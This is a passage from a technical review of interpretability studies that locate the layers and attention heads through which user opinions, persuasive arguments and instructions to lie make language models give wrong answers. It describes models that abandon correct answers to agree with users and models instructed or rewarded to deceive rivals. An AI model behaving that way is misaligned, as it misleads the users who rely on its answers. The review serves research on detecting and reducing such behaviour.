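Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the arrival of the opinion from the choice of an answer. They began with 2,476 four-option questions from 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering. They left out mathematics and formal logic because multi-step calculation probably works differently from recalling a fact. They kept a question only if it passed the four screens described earlier: the model answered correctly without any opinion, after every swap of letters, and after every swap of texts, and at least one wrong opinion flipped its answer. Passing the letter-swap screen also guarantees that the model answers correctly in the control run.

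Each remaining question has three versions: a plain prompt, a deceptive prompt that includes the user's opinion, and a control prompt with the answer labels swapped. In the helium example, the control gives helium the label (B) and hydrogen the label (D). The model changes its answer from (D) to (B) in both altered prompts, but (B) is correct only in the control.

Patching the plain run's state into the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17, but patching it into the deceptive run began to restore (D) at around layer 12. The question and the change of letter are the same in both cases, so the difference in depth must come from the opinion.

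They call the earlier step opinion registration. The opinion reaches the last position, but not yet in a form that the output matrix can convert into a letter. In the later step, answer retrieval, the model writes a candidate answer to that position in such a form. They found the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The estimate that registration starts at layer 12 in Llama is probably too late, because attention heads in later layers can put back an opinion that a patch removes too early.

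However, the control can miss the plain run's answer because it detects that answer only as a letter. Suppose the plain run's state at layer 14 already contains "helium" but no letter. In the label-swapped prompt, later layers would convert "helium" to its new label, (B), and the patch would seem to do nothing. In the deceptive prompt, patching in the same state would restore (D).

| What the copied plain state contains | Answer in the deceptive run | Answer in the label-swapped run |
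|---|---|---|
| No opinion and no answer | (D), if the opinion doesn't return | (B) |
| "Helium", without a letter | (D) | (B) |
| The letter (D) | (D) | (D) |

The first two rows predict the same results, so a patch that works at layers 12 to 16 could be removing the opinion or supplying a choice that has no letter yet. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* proposes that models select an option before binding it to a symbol, which would make the second possibility plausible. Chen and colleagues provide evidence for removal. They found that switching off a few early attention heads, without supplying anything in their place, restores many correct answers and largely preserves accuracy on plain prompts. On either reading, the runs diverge before the sharp change at layer 17, and this earlier divergence affects the answer.

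### A pointer to the user's answer

The opinion could reach the bracket either as hydrogen itself, encoded in some unfamiliar format, or as a pointer to whatever the user named. A pointer would no longer refer to hydrogen in another prompt. To test this, Chen and colleagues paired each of a set of open-ended trivia questions with an unrelated question. The user gave a wrong opinion on both. They copied the output of individual attention heads from the run on the first question into the run on the second and measured how much more probable the first question's wrong answer became.

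Heads that retrieve answers raised this probability substantially. Heads that carry the opinion had about a fifth of that effect, which suggests that they mostly write a pointer. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the opinion heads come earlier and their output has to persist through more layers of the second run, where a different opinion competes with it.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also affects the two steps differently. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its base model, using a bare assertion ("The answer is (B).") in place of the user's opinion. The ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the tuned one, while the average for the ten strongest late heads was nearly the same in both (0.117 and 0.118). If a single mechanism did both jobs, tuning would be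 unlikely to double the effect of one part and leave the other nearly unchanged.

### Steps before the last position

*Can LLMs Lie?* traces the process further back in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to before the reply begins, using prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" The chat format inserts a few tokens between the question and the reply to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. These tokens have no content of their own, but the logit lens decodes "Sydney" and "Melbourne" from them at intermediate and late layers.

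The researchers then disabled parts of the network on 200 such questions. Disabling the MLPs at these formatting tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. Blocking information from the subject of the question ("Australia") to these tokens disrupted lying most around layer 10, and blocking information from the instruction ("lie") disrupted it most around layers 11 and 12. The result seemed to reach the last position around layer 13. Prompts that asked for the truth didn't show this pattern.

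The exact order of the steps is uncertain because the five-layer windows in the first three tests overlap. A window centred on layer 10, for example, shares three layers with one centred on layer 12. The score for lying gives 9 points to a convincing lie, 3 to gibberish and 0 to the truth, so damaged output could account for part of a drop in the score. However, a check showed that disabling the MLPs brings back true answers. The results are good evidence that the model prepares a lie at earlier positions, several layers before layer 17, even if the separate steps overlap.

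### Truth directions that turn around

*Representations in Motion* looks for a gradual transformation in the activations. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" were true or false. They used one honest prompt and 156 instructions to lie, and excluded trials in which the model didn't follow the instruction. At each layer, they computed a truth direction $t_X$ for the honest runs and $t_Y$ for the lying runs, at a single token position and in the full activation space.

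The cosine between the two directions is close to 1 in the early layers. It starts to fall at around layer 9, passes through 0 in the middle of the network, and ends near −1. The researchers call this rotation and summarise it with the largest drop from any layer in the first half to any layer in the second:

$$r = \max_{i\,\in\,\text{first half},\ j\,\in\,\text{second half}} (c_i - c_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the cosine at layer $i$. The score can reach 2, for a complete reversal. It averaged 1.45 for lying. The researchers then shuffled the labels "true" and "false" 10,000 times and recomputed the score, which gave a p-value below 0.0001.

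They conclude that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction. The blog post *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* describes a similar sequence in Llama-2-7b-chat. Activations for honest and lying prompts separate at layers 8 to 9, and those for true and false statements separate at layers 13 to 14. The truth directions turn from parallel to opposite between about layers 13 and 19. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* also describes three stages, in a study of 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

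The result is much weaker for sycophancy, the kind of manipulation in the helium example. *Representations in Motion* reports the same two-stage pattern, with an average score of 1.16, but in the same shuffling test random labels scored at least this high about 63 percent of the time (p = 0.632). Another problem with the design is that the user's opinion is always wrong. The user says "I believe the statement is True" only about false statements, so the truth direction in the misled run also separates the two opinions the user might state.

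The parallel start is also less informative than it looks, because an imbalance of topics, such as more city names among the true statements, can keep the cosine close to 1 before the model has represented truth. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on every layer of the same Llama model in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* Under a deceptive instruction, the more accurate of their two kinds of probe scored 52 percent at layer 8, 58 percent at layer 9 and 79 percent at layer 14, where chance is 50 percent. They used different datasets, but these figures suggest that information about truth could still be emerging when the cosine begins to fall.

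Campbell and colleagues provide better evidence that a lying run first represents truth in the same way as an honest run. They trained probes on the outputs of attention heads in honest runs of LLaMA-2-70b-chat and tested them on lying runs. Before about layer 23 of 80, some probes identified true statements with about 90 percent accuracy. If the topics were balanced, the probes couldn't have reached that accuracy from city names alone. After that layer, the accuracy of many probes fell, in some cases to about 10 percent, which means those probes consistently classified true statements as false.

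### How a new answer could look like rotation

The model answers "True" to true statements in the honest run and "False" to them in the lying run, so a direction computed from true and false statements combines truth with the coming answer. The truth directions can therefore reverse between the runs even if the model's representation of truth does not.

Suppose an activation has one coordinate for truth and another for the answer. True and false statements differ by $T$ on the truth coordinate in both runs. On the answer coordinate they differ by $A$ in the honest run and by $-A$ in the lying run. Then

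$$t_X = (T, A), \qquad t_Y = (T, -A), \qquad \cos(t_X, t_Y) = \frac{T^2 - A^2}{T^2 + A^2}$$

If $T$ stays the same from layer to layer while $A$ grows from 0 to $3T$, the cosine falls smoothly from 1 to −0.8, passing through 0 when $A = T$. The plot would show a rotation even though the truth coordinate never changed.

Some reversal by the last layer is unavoidable. Let $u$ be the direction in that layer that raises the score of "True" relative to "False". Ignoring the final normalisation, a model that answers honestly in one run and falsely in the other must have $t_X \cdot u > 0$ and $t_Y \cdot u < 0$. The cosine need not reach −1, because the two directions may still agree in their components orthogonal to $u$, but the late part of the curve is weak evidence about how the model lies. The same requirement would also explain why the two directions rotate when the model switches from one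 person's left and right to another's, a task that involves no deception.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tests whether a model still represents the truth when a probe's readings are reversed. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be reading either. Jayabahu calls this ambiguity perfect aliasing. Training the probe on both kinds of trial makes the two distinguishable, because they differ on rival trials.

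The table shows how well the probes ranked the true bit on rival trials at the final layer. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is exactly backwards.

| Model | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie to rivals | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie to rivals | 0.019 | 1.000 |

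The two-coordinate example predicts this result. The first probe reads a mixture of truth and answer, so it fails when the two differ, while the second isolates the remaining information about the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so better separation of the labels may not account for the whole gain. More importantly, the prompt contains the bit, so the final layer may just retain a copy of the input. A model that has to recall whether Antananarivo is a country might not preserve that fact as well.

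Jayabahu also reports results for two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ally trials under different system prompts. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally trials under one of those prompts, but on the same set of rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Honest runs alone therefore don't determine a single truth direction, so a researcher could find a reversal with one probe and none with the other.

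If the answer coordinate grows gradually while the truth coordinate persists, the runs still diverge over many layers, so these objections don't refute the staged view. They do weaken the more specific claim that the model reverses its representation of the truth.

### Following individual prompts

Truth directions are averages over many statements, so *Representations in Motion* also follows single forward passes. The researchers projected the activation at each layer onto three directions. The first separates true from false statements, the second separates honest from lying runs, and the third separates successful lies from failed ones, in which the model was instructed to lie but told the truth. The paths for the three kinds of trial start close together and diverge around layer 9, where the rotation also begins.

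A classifier that used the projections from all layers identified the kind of trial with 90 percent accuracy, and with 77 percent accuracy on instructions it had not seen in training. Chance is 33 percent, but a higher baseline is more appropriate because the prompt alone distinguishes honest trials from the rest. If the three kinds are equally common, recognising every honest trial and guessing between successful and failed lies would give 67 percent accuracy, only 10 points below the result for new instructions. The classifier also had access to the last layers, where the answer is easy to read, so its accuracy doesn't show that the outcome of a trial is predictable at layer 9.

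To look for a cause, the researchers patched attention heads, replacing a head's activation in the honest run with its average over lying runs. They used 20 instructions to lie, with up to 100 examples for each. Only a few heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, had a large effect on the answer. When they patched the most effective heads at the same time, the shift towards lying and the amount of rotation increased together. Patching the same number of random heads changed little.

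The researchers say this doesn't show that rotation causes lying, and suggest that both have a common cause. Their caution is justified, because any patch that makes the honest run answer falsely must also reverse its truth direction along $u$ in the last layer. Any successful patch would therefore come with some increase in rotation. The effective heads are also at least four layers after the rotation's reported onset, so they can't start it.

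An average over lying runs on many statements is the same whichever statement the model is judging, so it can contain an instruction to answer falsely but not the false answer to a particular statement. To the extent that the patched model reverses its answers, other parts of the network must apply that instruction to the statement. The staged view predicts this kind of division of labour, and the evidence for it here doesn't depend on how one interprets the rotation.

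### Early differences and the trace of the prompt

A prompt that tells a model to lie contains different words from an honest one, and those words change the activations whether or not they affect the answer. Long and colleagues tried to separate the effect of deception from the effect of wording by comparing three instructions. One told the model that it was honest and must be truthful, one told it that it was dishonest and must be deceptive, and a neutral one only asked for "True" or "False". On simple affirmative statements, the deceptive instruction reduced Llama's accuracy from 97 to 10 percent.

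Long and colleagues converted the activations at each layer with a sparse autoencoder, averaged each feature over the whole dataset, and compared the averages for different instructions. In Llama, the averages for the truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. Their cosine similarity and the share of active features they had in common both fell, and the distance between them peaked at layer 16. The averages for the truthful and neutral instructions stayed close throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Long and colleagues describe the shifts as concentrated in the early-to-middle layers, but in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the strong shifts came between layers 16 and 32. The autoencoders for Llama also come from the base model, so they may describe the instruction-tuned version less accurately.

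They interpret these shifts as a reshaping of the model's truth axis, but averages over a whole dataset can't show that. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 for true statements and 0 for false ones under the truthful instruction, and the reverse under the deceptive instruction. If the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, the feature's average is 2 under both instructions, so a complete reversal produces no shift. Conversely, a feature that responds to the word "dishonest" produces a large shift even if it is unrelated to whether any statement is true.

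Their probes have a related limitation. Long and colleagues trained them to predict the answer the model should give under each instruction, and accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama under all three. They infer that the model preserves the factual signal and changes its choice of word later. But the prescribed answer under the deceptive instruction is the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a truth probe turns it into a probe for that answer. Both probes have the same accuracy, so accuracy can't show whether the model represents the truth or the prescribed answer.

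The neutral prompt is still a useful control, since it shows that telling the model to be honest changes little. But it doesn't match the deceptive prompt's vocabulary or its instruction to reverse answers. A closer control would include that instruction without mentioning lies. Campbell and colleagues wrote such a prompt, telling the model to output "True" if a statement is false and "False" if it is true, but they used it as another way to induce lying.

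*Rift* (2026) compares deceptive runs of GPT-2, a small and old model, with runs of a "naive liar", a control that gives the same wrong answers without contradicting what it has learned. It counts how many different top guesses the logit lens produces across the upper layers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, this count distinguished deceptive runs from naive ones with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, so a wrong answer alone doesn't explain the difference. Because the count covers only the upper layers, it can't show where the conflict begins.

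The trace of the prompt is less of a problem in *Representations in Motion*, because truth directions aren't affected by any shift common to all statements. The rotation that starts at layer 9 can't come from such a shift, though it may come from the developing answer.

The trace matters somewhat, because an instruction can't affect the last position until it arrives there. In *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, the distance between honest and lying runs on the same statement rose suddenly at around layer 8 of Llama-2-7b-chat. If that distance reflected only different words somewhere in the prompt, it would probably rise more gradually from the first layer. But an instruction can arrive without producing a lie. In Qwen-1.8b-chat, a much smaller model, the representations of the two prompts also separated, yet the answers to both were true. In *Representations in Motion*, failed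 lies followed the same path as successful ones along the direction that separates honest from lying runs.

Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence that an early difference matters, because changing the model's state at layers 12 to 16 changes its answer, at least on questions where a wrong opinion sways the model.

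## The case for a few attention heads instead of a layer

Only attention heads can move information between token positions, so some of them must bring the user's opinion to the last position at layers 12 to 16. But layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, contains 32 heads and an MLP, most of which may have nothing to do with the misleading text. On the head-level view, a handful of heads produce the effect, so locating the divergence means identifying those heads as well as their layer. The effects of heads in the same layer can also cancel out. If one head raises hydrogen's lead by 2 logits and another lowers it by 2, restoring the whole layer leaves the lead unchanged.

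A head does two separable things. At position $i$ it computes

$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp(r_i^\top W_{QK}\, r_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines how much attention each earlier position gets, and $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from there. The outputs of all heads add up in the stream, so a researcher can patch one head, or ablate it (delete its output), without directly changing the others.

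### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues found that late attention heads, rather than late MLPs, cause most of the loss in accuracy when a prompt contains mislabelled examples. To find the heads responsible, they looked for "false induction heads", which have three properties. Such a head attends to the labels of earlier examples, attends more to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the current one, and raises the probability of the labels it attends to. In their toy dataset, the false examples label vegetables as "sport". Given "beet", a false induction head attends to the word "sport" after "tomato" and "garlic", and makes "sport" more likely.

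The prefix-matching score covers the first two properties:

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{\text{same class}} \text{Att}(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{\text{other classes}} \text{Att}(x, y_i)$$

where $\text{Att}(x, y_i)$ is the attention from the current input to the label of example $i$, and $C$ is the number of classes. With three classes, a head that puts 0.7 of its attention on same-class labels and 0.1 on the others scores 0.65. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a balanced set of labels scores 0. The scores stay low in early layers and rise around the critical layers.

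Halawi and colleagues then set the output of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1 percent of the total, to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones by 38.9 percent on average over 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy only slightly when the examples were correct. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The five heads also have the third property. Measured with the logit lens, their outputs raise the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with an average of −0.04 for random sets of five heads.

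This result is more impressive beside the earlier experiment on whole layers, where switching off all 192 heads after layer 16 narrowed the gap in average accuracy by about 40 percent. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one averages over datasets before taking the ratio and the other afterwards, but the other late heads seem to add little. Halawi and colleagues also chose the five heads using only the toy dataset, so the result on film reviews or news topics can't come from tuning.

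The effect was less reliable when only half the examples had false labels. In that setting, removing the same heads narrowed the gap by 15 percent on average but widened it slightly on the hate-speech dataset Ethos.

### A head that copies one of four options

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of a misled run at the level of heads in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They put a short argument for a wrong option before the four answer choices. In one item, the correct option is Ferdinand Magellan, and the argument praises Christopher Columbus as a skilled navigator. The honest prompt replaces the argument with "I don't have a preferred answer here." When given the argument, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier version of the model in the helium example, abandoned its correct answer in 47 percent of cases, despite instructions to put accuracy above agreement.

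For each head and each MLP, the researchers copied its output from the honest run into the misled run and computed a restoration score:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p_i(\text{correct} \mid c \text{ patched}) - p_i(\text{correct} \mid \text{misled})\Big]$$

Most components scored close to zero. Head 24 of layer 17 scored 47.3 percentage points, and the next best head in the model scored 12.0. Within layer 17, the second-best head scored 6.0. This is the best single piece of evidence that a layer is too coarse a unit. However, the sample is fairly small, with 277 pairs of prompts built from 64 questions.

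Sun and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads decision heads. They analyzed the output of head 24 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions explained 84.5 percent of the variance, and the fourth added only 1.9 percent. In these three dimensions, the outputs form four clusters, one for each answer letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron. In the honest run, the output lies near the corner for the correct option. It moves to the corner for the promoted option when persuasion succeeds and otherwise stays where it was.

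Any four points in general position form a tetrahedron, so a head that writes a different vector for each of four options will produce this shape. The head writes little else that affects the answer, which is the more useful finding. Patching only the three-dimensional part of its output recovered 50.4 points, while patching the rest of the output changed the probability by less than half a point.

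The corners also follow from the fact that a head's output is a weighted mixture of what it copies from each position. Equal attention to Magellan and Columbus would put the output halfway along the edge between their corners, so outputs near the corners mean that the head usually attends almost entirely to one option. Even a gradual change in the scores could produce a jump, because attention depends on them exponentially. If Magellan's score leads Columbus's by 3 and then trails by 3, Magellan's share of the attention given to the two falls from 95 to 5 percent. Just over half of that fall occurs while the lead goes from 1 to −1. The study also excluded near-ties from its patching sample, and those cases would be the most likely to produce intermediate outputs.

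### Attention accounts for most of the change

Persuasion could change where the head attends or the content at those positions. Sun and colleagues separated the two by copying only the attention pattern from the honest run and leaving the content at each position as it was in the misled run. In Llama, this recovered 42.1 points, compared with 47.3 from copying the whole output.

| Model | Decision head | Whole output (points) | Attention pattern only (points) |
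|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Layer 18, head 19 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 24, head 31 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 24, head 29 | 28.4 | 19.9 |

Redirected attention accounts for about 89 percent of the effect in Llama and between 70 and 87 percent in the other models. The rest of the effect suggests that persuasion also changes the content of the option tokens, more so in OLMo and Qwen than in Llama.

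The next step was to find what directs the attention. The score that a decision head gives to position $j$ is $r_q^\top W_{QK}\, r_j$, where $r_q$ is the stream at the last position. $W_{QK}$ responds to many features at once. Sun and colleagues approximated it with a single direction on each side, $u_q$ and $u_k$, which gives a matrix of rank one:

$$r_q^\top W_{QK}\, r_j \approx (u_q \cdot r_q)\;\gamma\;(u_k \cdot r_j), \qquad \gamma = u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k$$

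Sun and colleagues fitted the two directions to reproduce the head's attention scores at all positions, without using the answers. The first two factors are the same for all four options and were positive on every prompt tested, so they can sharpen the attention but can't change how the options rank. The option with the largest value of $u_k \cdot r_j$, which they call the option-routing feature, therefore gets the most attention. (This ignores the head's encoding of word order, which made almost no difference to which option got the most attention.)

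The test removed the feature from every position and added it back at one chosen option, at eight times its usual standard deviation. Each option was chosen in turn, so the baseline is 25 percent. Llama picked the chosen option 56 percent of the time and Qwen 90 percent, while with random directions the rate stayed at about 25 percent. The feature clearly affects the choice. But the intervention was very strong, and Llama still picked a different option 44 percent of the time, so other components must also affect the answer.

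### How the persuasive words reach the decision head

The decision head also picks the correct option in the honest run, so it isn't specific to persuasion. Like the sharp layer, it could mark where the model settles on an answer, whatever the reason. The divergence has to begin earlier, where something changes the routing feature on the option tokens.

Sun and colleagues replaced the promoted name in the argument with a generic phrase, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They kept only versions that restored the correct answer. They then swapped attention outputs at the option tokens between the prompts with and without the name, one layer at a time. The largest effects came several layers before the decision head. Holding the decision head's attention fixed during these swaps suppressed much of the change in the answer, which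 is good evidence that the earlier layers act through that head.

Chen and colleagues object that this work locates the upstream stage only as a band of layers. Sun and colleagues partly answer this objection in an appendix, where they select eight upstream heads per model and patch them together. Copying the heads' outputs from the named prompt into the anonymous one reproduced 72 percent of the difference in the correct answer's probability in Llama, but only 32 percent in Qwen and 12 percent in Gemma. The reverse patch reproduced 46, 26 and 63 percent, respectively. The upstream stage is therefore less compact than the decision stage, at least outside Llama.

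These heads take information from the persuasive names. When the model processes the promoted option's text, they send 40 percent of their attention to the argument. Of that, 29 percent goes to pieces of the name, which make up under 6 percent of the argument's tokens, though more than half goes to other words. The selection rule also required each head to send at least 10 percent of its attention to the argument, so their attention to it partly reflects how they were chosen.

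### Heads that carry the user's opinion

To find heads that act before the model retrieves an answer, Chen and colleagues repeated their two patching experiments one head at a time. Patching a head that only retrieves answers should have a similar effect in the run with the user's opinion and in the label-swapped control, while patching a head that carries the opinion should have an effect only when the prompt includes an opinion.

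In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads from layer 17 onwards behave like the first kind, and their effects in the two experiments correlate at 0.85. Before layer 17 the correlation is only 0.26, and a few heads have large effects when there is an opinion to remove and almost none in the control. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads. Linear probes support the distinction. In the misled run, they can decode the user's answer from the opinion heads, but mostly not the correct one. The later heads contain whichever answer the model is about to give. These answer-retrieval heads seem to play the same role as Sun and colleagues' decision heads.

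This experiment uses only questions where the opinion flips the answer, so the sycophancy rate starts at 100 percent. Restoring the four strongest opinion heads from the plain run lowered it to 13.5 percent in Llama. Ablation had a similar effect and is more practical because it needs no honest run to copy from. Deleting a single head raised accuracy under the misleading opinion by up to 44 percentage points, while accuracy on plain questions fell by at most 6 points.

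| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy after patching the strongest heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) |
| Largest gain from deleting one head, with opinion | 44 points | 16.0 points | 17.8 points |
| Largest loss from deleting one head, plain question | 6 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

The signal is more spread out in Mistral and Gemma, a difference that Chen and colleagues report but don't explain. The number of heads can't be the reason, since Mistral has 1,024 heads, as many as Llama, and Gemma has only 672. Differences in training are a likelier cause. It is also unclear whether the heads each carry a different part of the opinion or mostly repeat the same signal, since restoring one head would have a small effect in either case.

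The opinion heads and the persuasion heads may also redirect the same later heads by different routes. Sun and colleagues placed their arguments before the options, so the option tokens can attend to them. In one of Chen and colleagues' formats, the user states the opinion in a second turn, after the options. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the option tokens can't carry that opinion, yet eight of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama are the same as in the original format. These heads write to the last position, which supplies $r_q$. In the rank-one approximation, a change in $r_q$ can't reorder the options. So if a pointer to the user's answer redirects the retrieval heads, it must use some part of $W_{QK}$ that the single routing feature leaves out.

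### Heads that sycophancy and lying share

A small set of heads would be more useful if it worked for several kinds of misled run, and Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that it does. The study covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For sycophancy, Pandey compared prompts in which the user states a wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?" with prompts in which the stated answer is right. For what the study calls factual lying, Pandey compared false statements with true ones. Each head's score is how much its output differs between the two conditions.

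Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads for one task are also top heads for the other. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the 13 shared heads raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy on true-or-false questions rose only from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey concludes that these heads register the user's error and that later components override them.

These can't be opinion heads, because deleting opinion heads makes a model less sycophantic. The difference comes from the choice of prompts. Both of Pandey's sycophancy prompts contain an opinion, so comparing them cancels out anything heads do with opinions in general and leaves whether the claim is wrong. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism. Overlap with factual lying is then almost inevitable, since "Am I correct?" is a true-or-false question. The overlap was smaller for real lies, where Pandey instructed seven models to assert a falsehood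 and found that they shared between 25 and 74 percent of their top heads with sycophancy.

Pandey's causal evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that much other work relies on. Ranking its heads by the size of their output gave 21 shared heads out of 32, but ranking them by patching gave only 3 out of 15. That is still well above the 0.2 or so shared heads expected by chance, but the smaller overlap suggests that many heads respond to a false claim without affecting the answer.

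The main result reversed in Qwen3-8B, where zeroing the shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 points. But before the intervention, this model agreed with the user every time and scored 50 percent on the true-or-false questions. A model that said "yes" or "true" to everything would get the same scores, so Qwen gives little evidence about sycophancy or the recognition of errors.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about truth and sycophancy. They studied Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B when a user challenges a correct answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In Gemma, only 32 percent of the 32 heads most predictive of sycophancy were also among the 32 most predictive of truthfulness, and the two sets of probe directions had an average cosine of −0.22. Pandey attributes the low overlap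 to differences in prompt format. The user's message could also matter, because "are you sure?" contains no claim for the model to assess.

Genadi and colleagues' comparison of components supports the head-level view more directly. A probe on Gemma's residual stream distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic dialogues with 99.6 percent accuracy, though it may have learned to recognise an apology in the model's reply. They then steered the model by adding each probe's direction to its activations. The table shows how often correct answers became wrong after the user challenged them.

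| Where the researchers steered | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, even though the signal was almost perfectly readable in the residual stream. The advantage was modest in Gemma, and in Llama random directions account for 9 points of the 27-point fall. Genadi and colleagues searched over the number of heads and the strength of steering, which may have favoured the heads over the other components.

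The selected heads attend mostly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology. An earlier paper, *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), compared how much attention the 64 heads with the largest effect on sycophantic answers and the remaining heads give to the sentence in which the user challenges the model. It found the 64 heads with path patching, which transmits a patched activation along selected connections only, and then checked them with mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average. This disturbs the network less than setting the output to zero.

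### When other components compensate

All of these experiments judge a component's importance by the effect of changing it, but that effect can be misleading. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a language model as it recalled facts, and found that another layer would compensate for the missing one. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might teach it to compensate. They also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the model's leading answer. If an ablation weakens that answer and these MLPs then suppress it less, the output will change less than the ablated layer's own contribution would suggest.

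Suppose an opinion head adds 2 logits to hydrogen's lead, and deleting it causes later components to add back 1.5. The experiment then shows a change of only 0.5. Two heads that duplicate each other can both appear irrelevant, because deleting either one alone changes nothing. Conversely, a backup head may look essential once the main head is gone, although it does very little in the intact model.

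McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and didn't study misled runs, so their results don't show how large the error from compensation is here. Compensation tends to shrink effects, so it probably hasn't inflated the large ones, such as the 38.9 percent for false induction heads or the 44 points for one opinion head. Zeroing a head can also cause unrelated damage, but that would be unlikely to bring back correct answers. The near-zero scores of the other heads are much less reliable, and they are the evidence for the other half of the head-level claim, that the rest of the layer is doing something else.

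In Qwen3-4B, patching the two decision heads separately recovered 28.0 and 36.0 points, but patching them together recovered 79.7, more than the sum of 64.0. Testing the heads only one at a time would therefore have underestimated their combined effect, though some of the excess may come from measuring probabilities instead of logits.

Redundancy may also increase with size. In Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey replaced the outputs of all 57 shared heads with their averages, and sycophancy rose by only 3.5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Patching the same heads recovered 13.1 percent of the gap between the two runs, compared with 0.7 percent for random heads. Pandey attributes the difference to redundancy. That is plausible, but the 57 heads are about 1 percent of the model's total, and one would also expect a result like 13.1 percent if most of the effect lay in other heads.

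Testing heads in groups reduces the problem. Chen and colleagues do this with cumulative patching, and in Llama, patching four heads removes most of the sycophancy, so hidden backups can contribute little. For Mistral and Gemma, one could compare the effect of patching ten heads together with the sum of their separate effects, measured in logits. A joint effect well above the sum would suggest that the heads duplicate one another, while one close to the sum would suggest that each contributes separately. One could also restore every early head except those ten. If the model still gave the user's answer, the ten heads would be enough to carry the user's opinion.

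## Why studies name different layers, in one model and across models

Six measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, place the divergence between honest and misled runs anywhere from layer 9 to layer 23. Most of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers measured. The disagreement between models is more serious, because applying the same rule to several models gives different depths.

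| Layer | What changes there | Method | Misleading prompt | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 9 | Truth directions start to turn apart | Cosine similarity | Instruction to lie | True or False |
| About 12 | Patching starts to restore the correct answer | Patching, scored in logits | User's opinion | Letter |
| 14–18 | Recovery rises from partial to nearly complete | Patching, scored in probability | Three named peers | Letter |
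| 17 | The wrong letter overtakes the correct one on average | Logit lens | Three named peers | Letter |
| About 19 | The two runs favour different letters | Logit lens, rescaled | User's opinion | Letter |
| About 23 | The provisional answers differ most | KL divergence through the logit lens | User's opinion | Letter |

The first figure comes from *Representations in Motion*, the second from Chen and colleagues, the next two from Kumarappan and Mujoo, and the last two from Wang and colleagues.

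Gaps of one layer in this table mean little, because layer numbering differs between studies. Chen and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 31, and Wang and colleagues number them from 1 to 32. Kumarappan and Mujoo take 33 readings, numbered from 0 to 32. Layer 19 in the fifth row is layer 18 under the second row's numbering.

### Three layers from one curve

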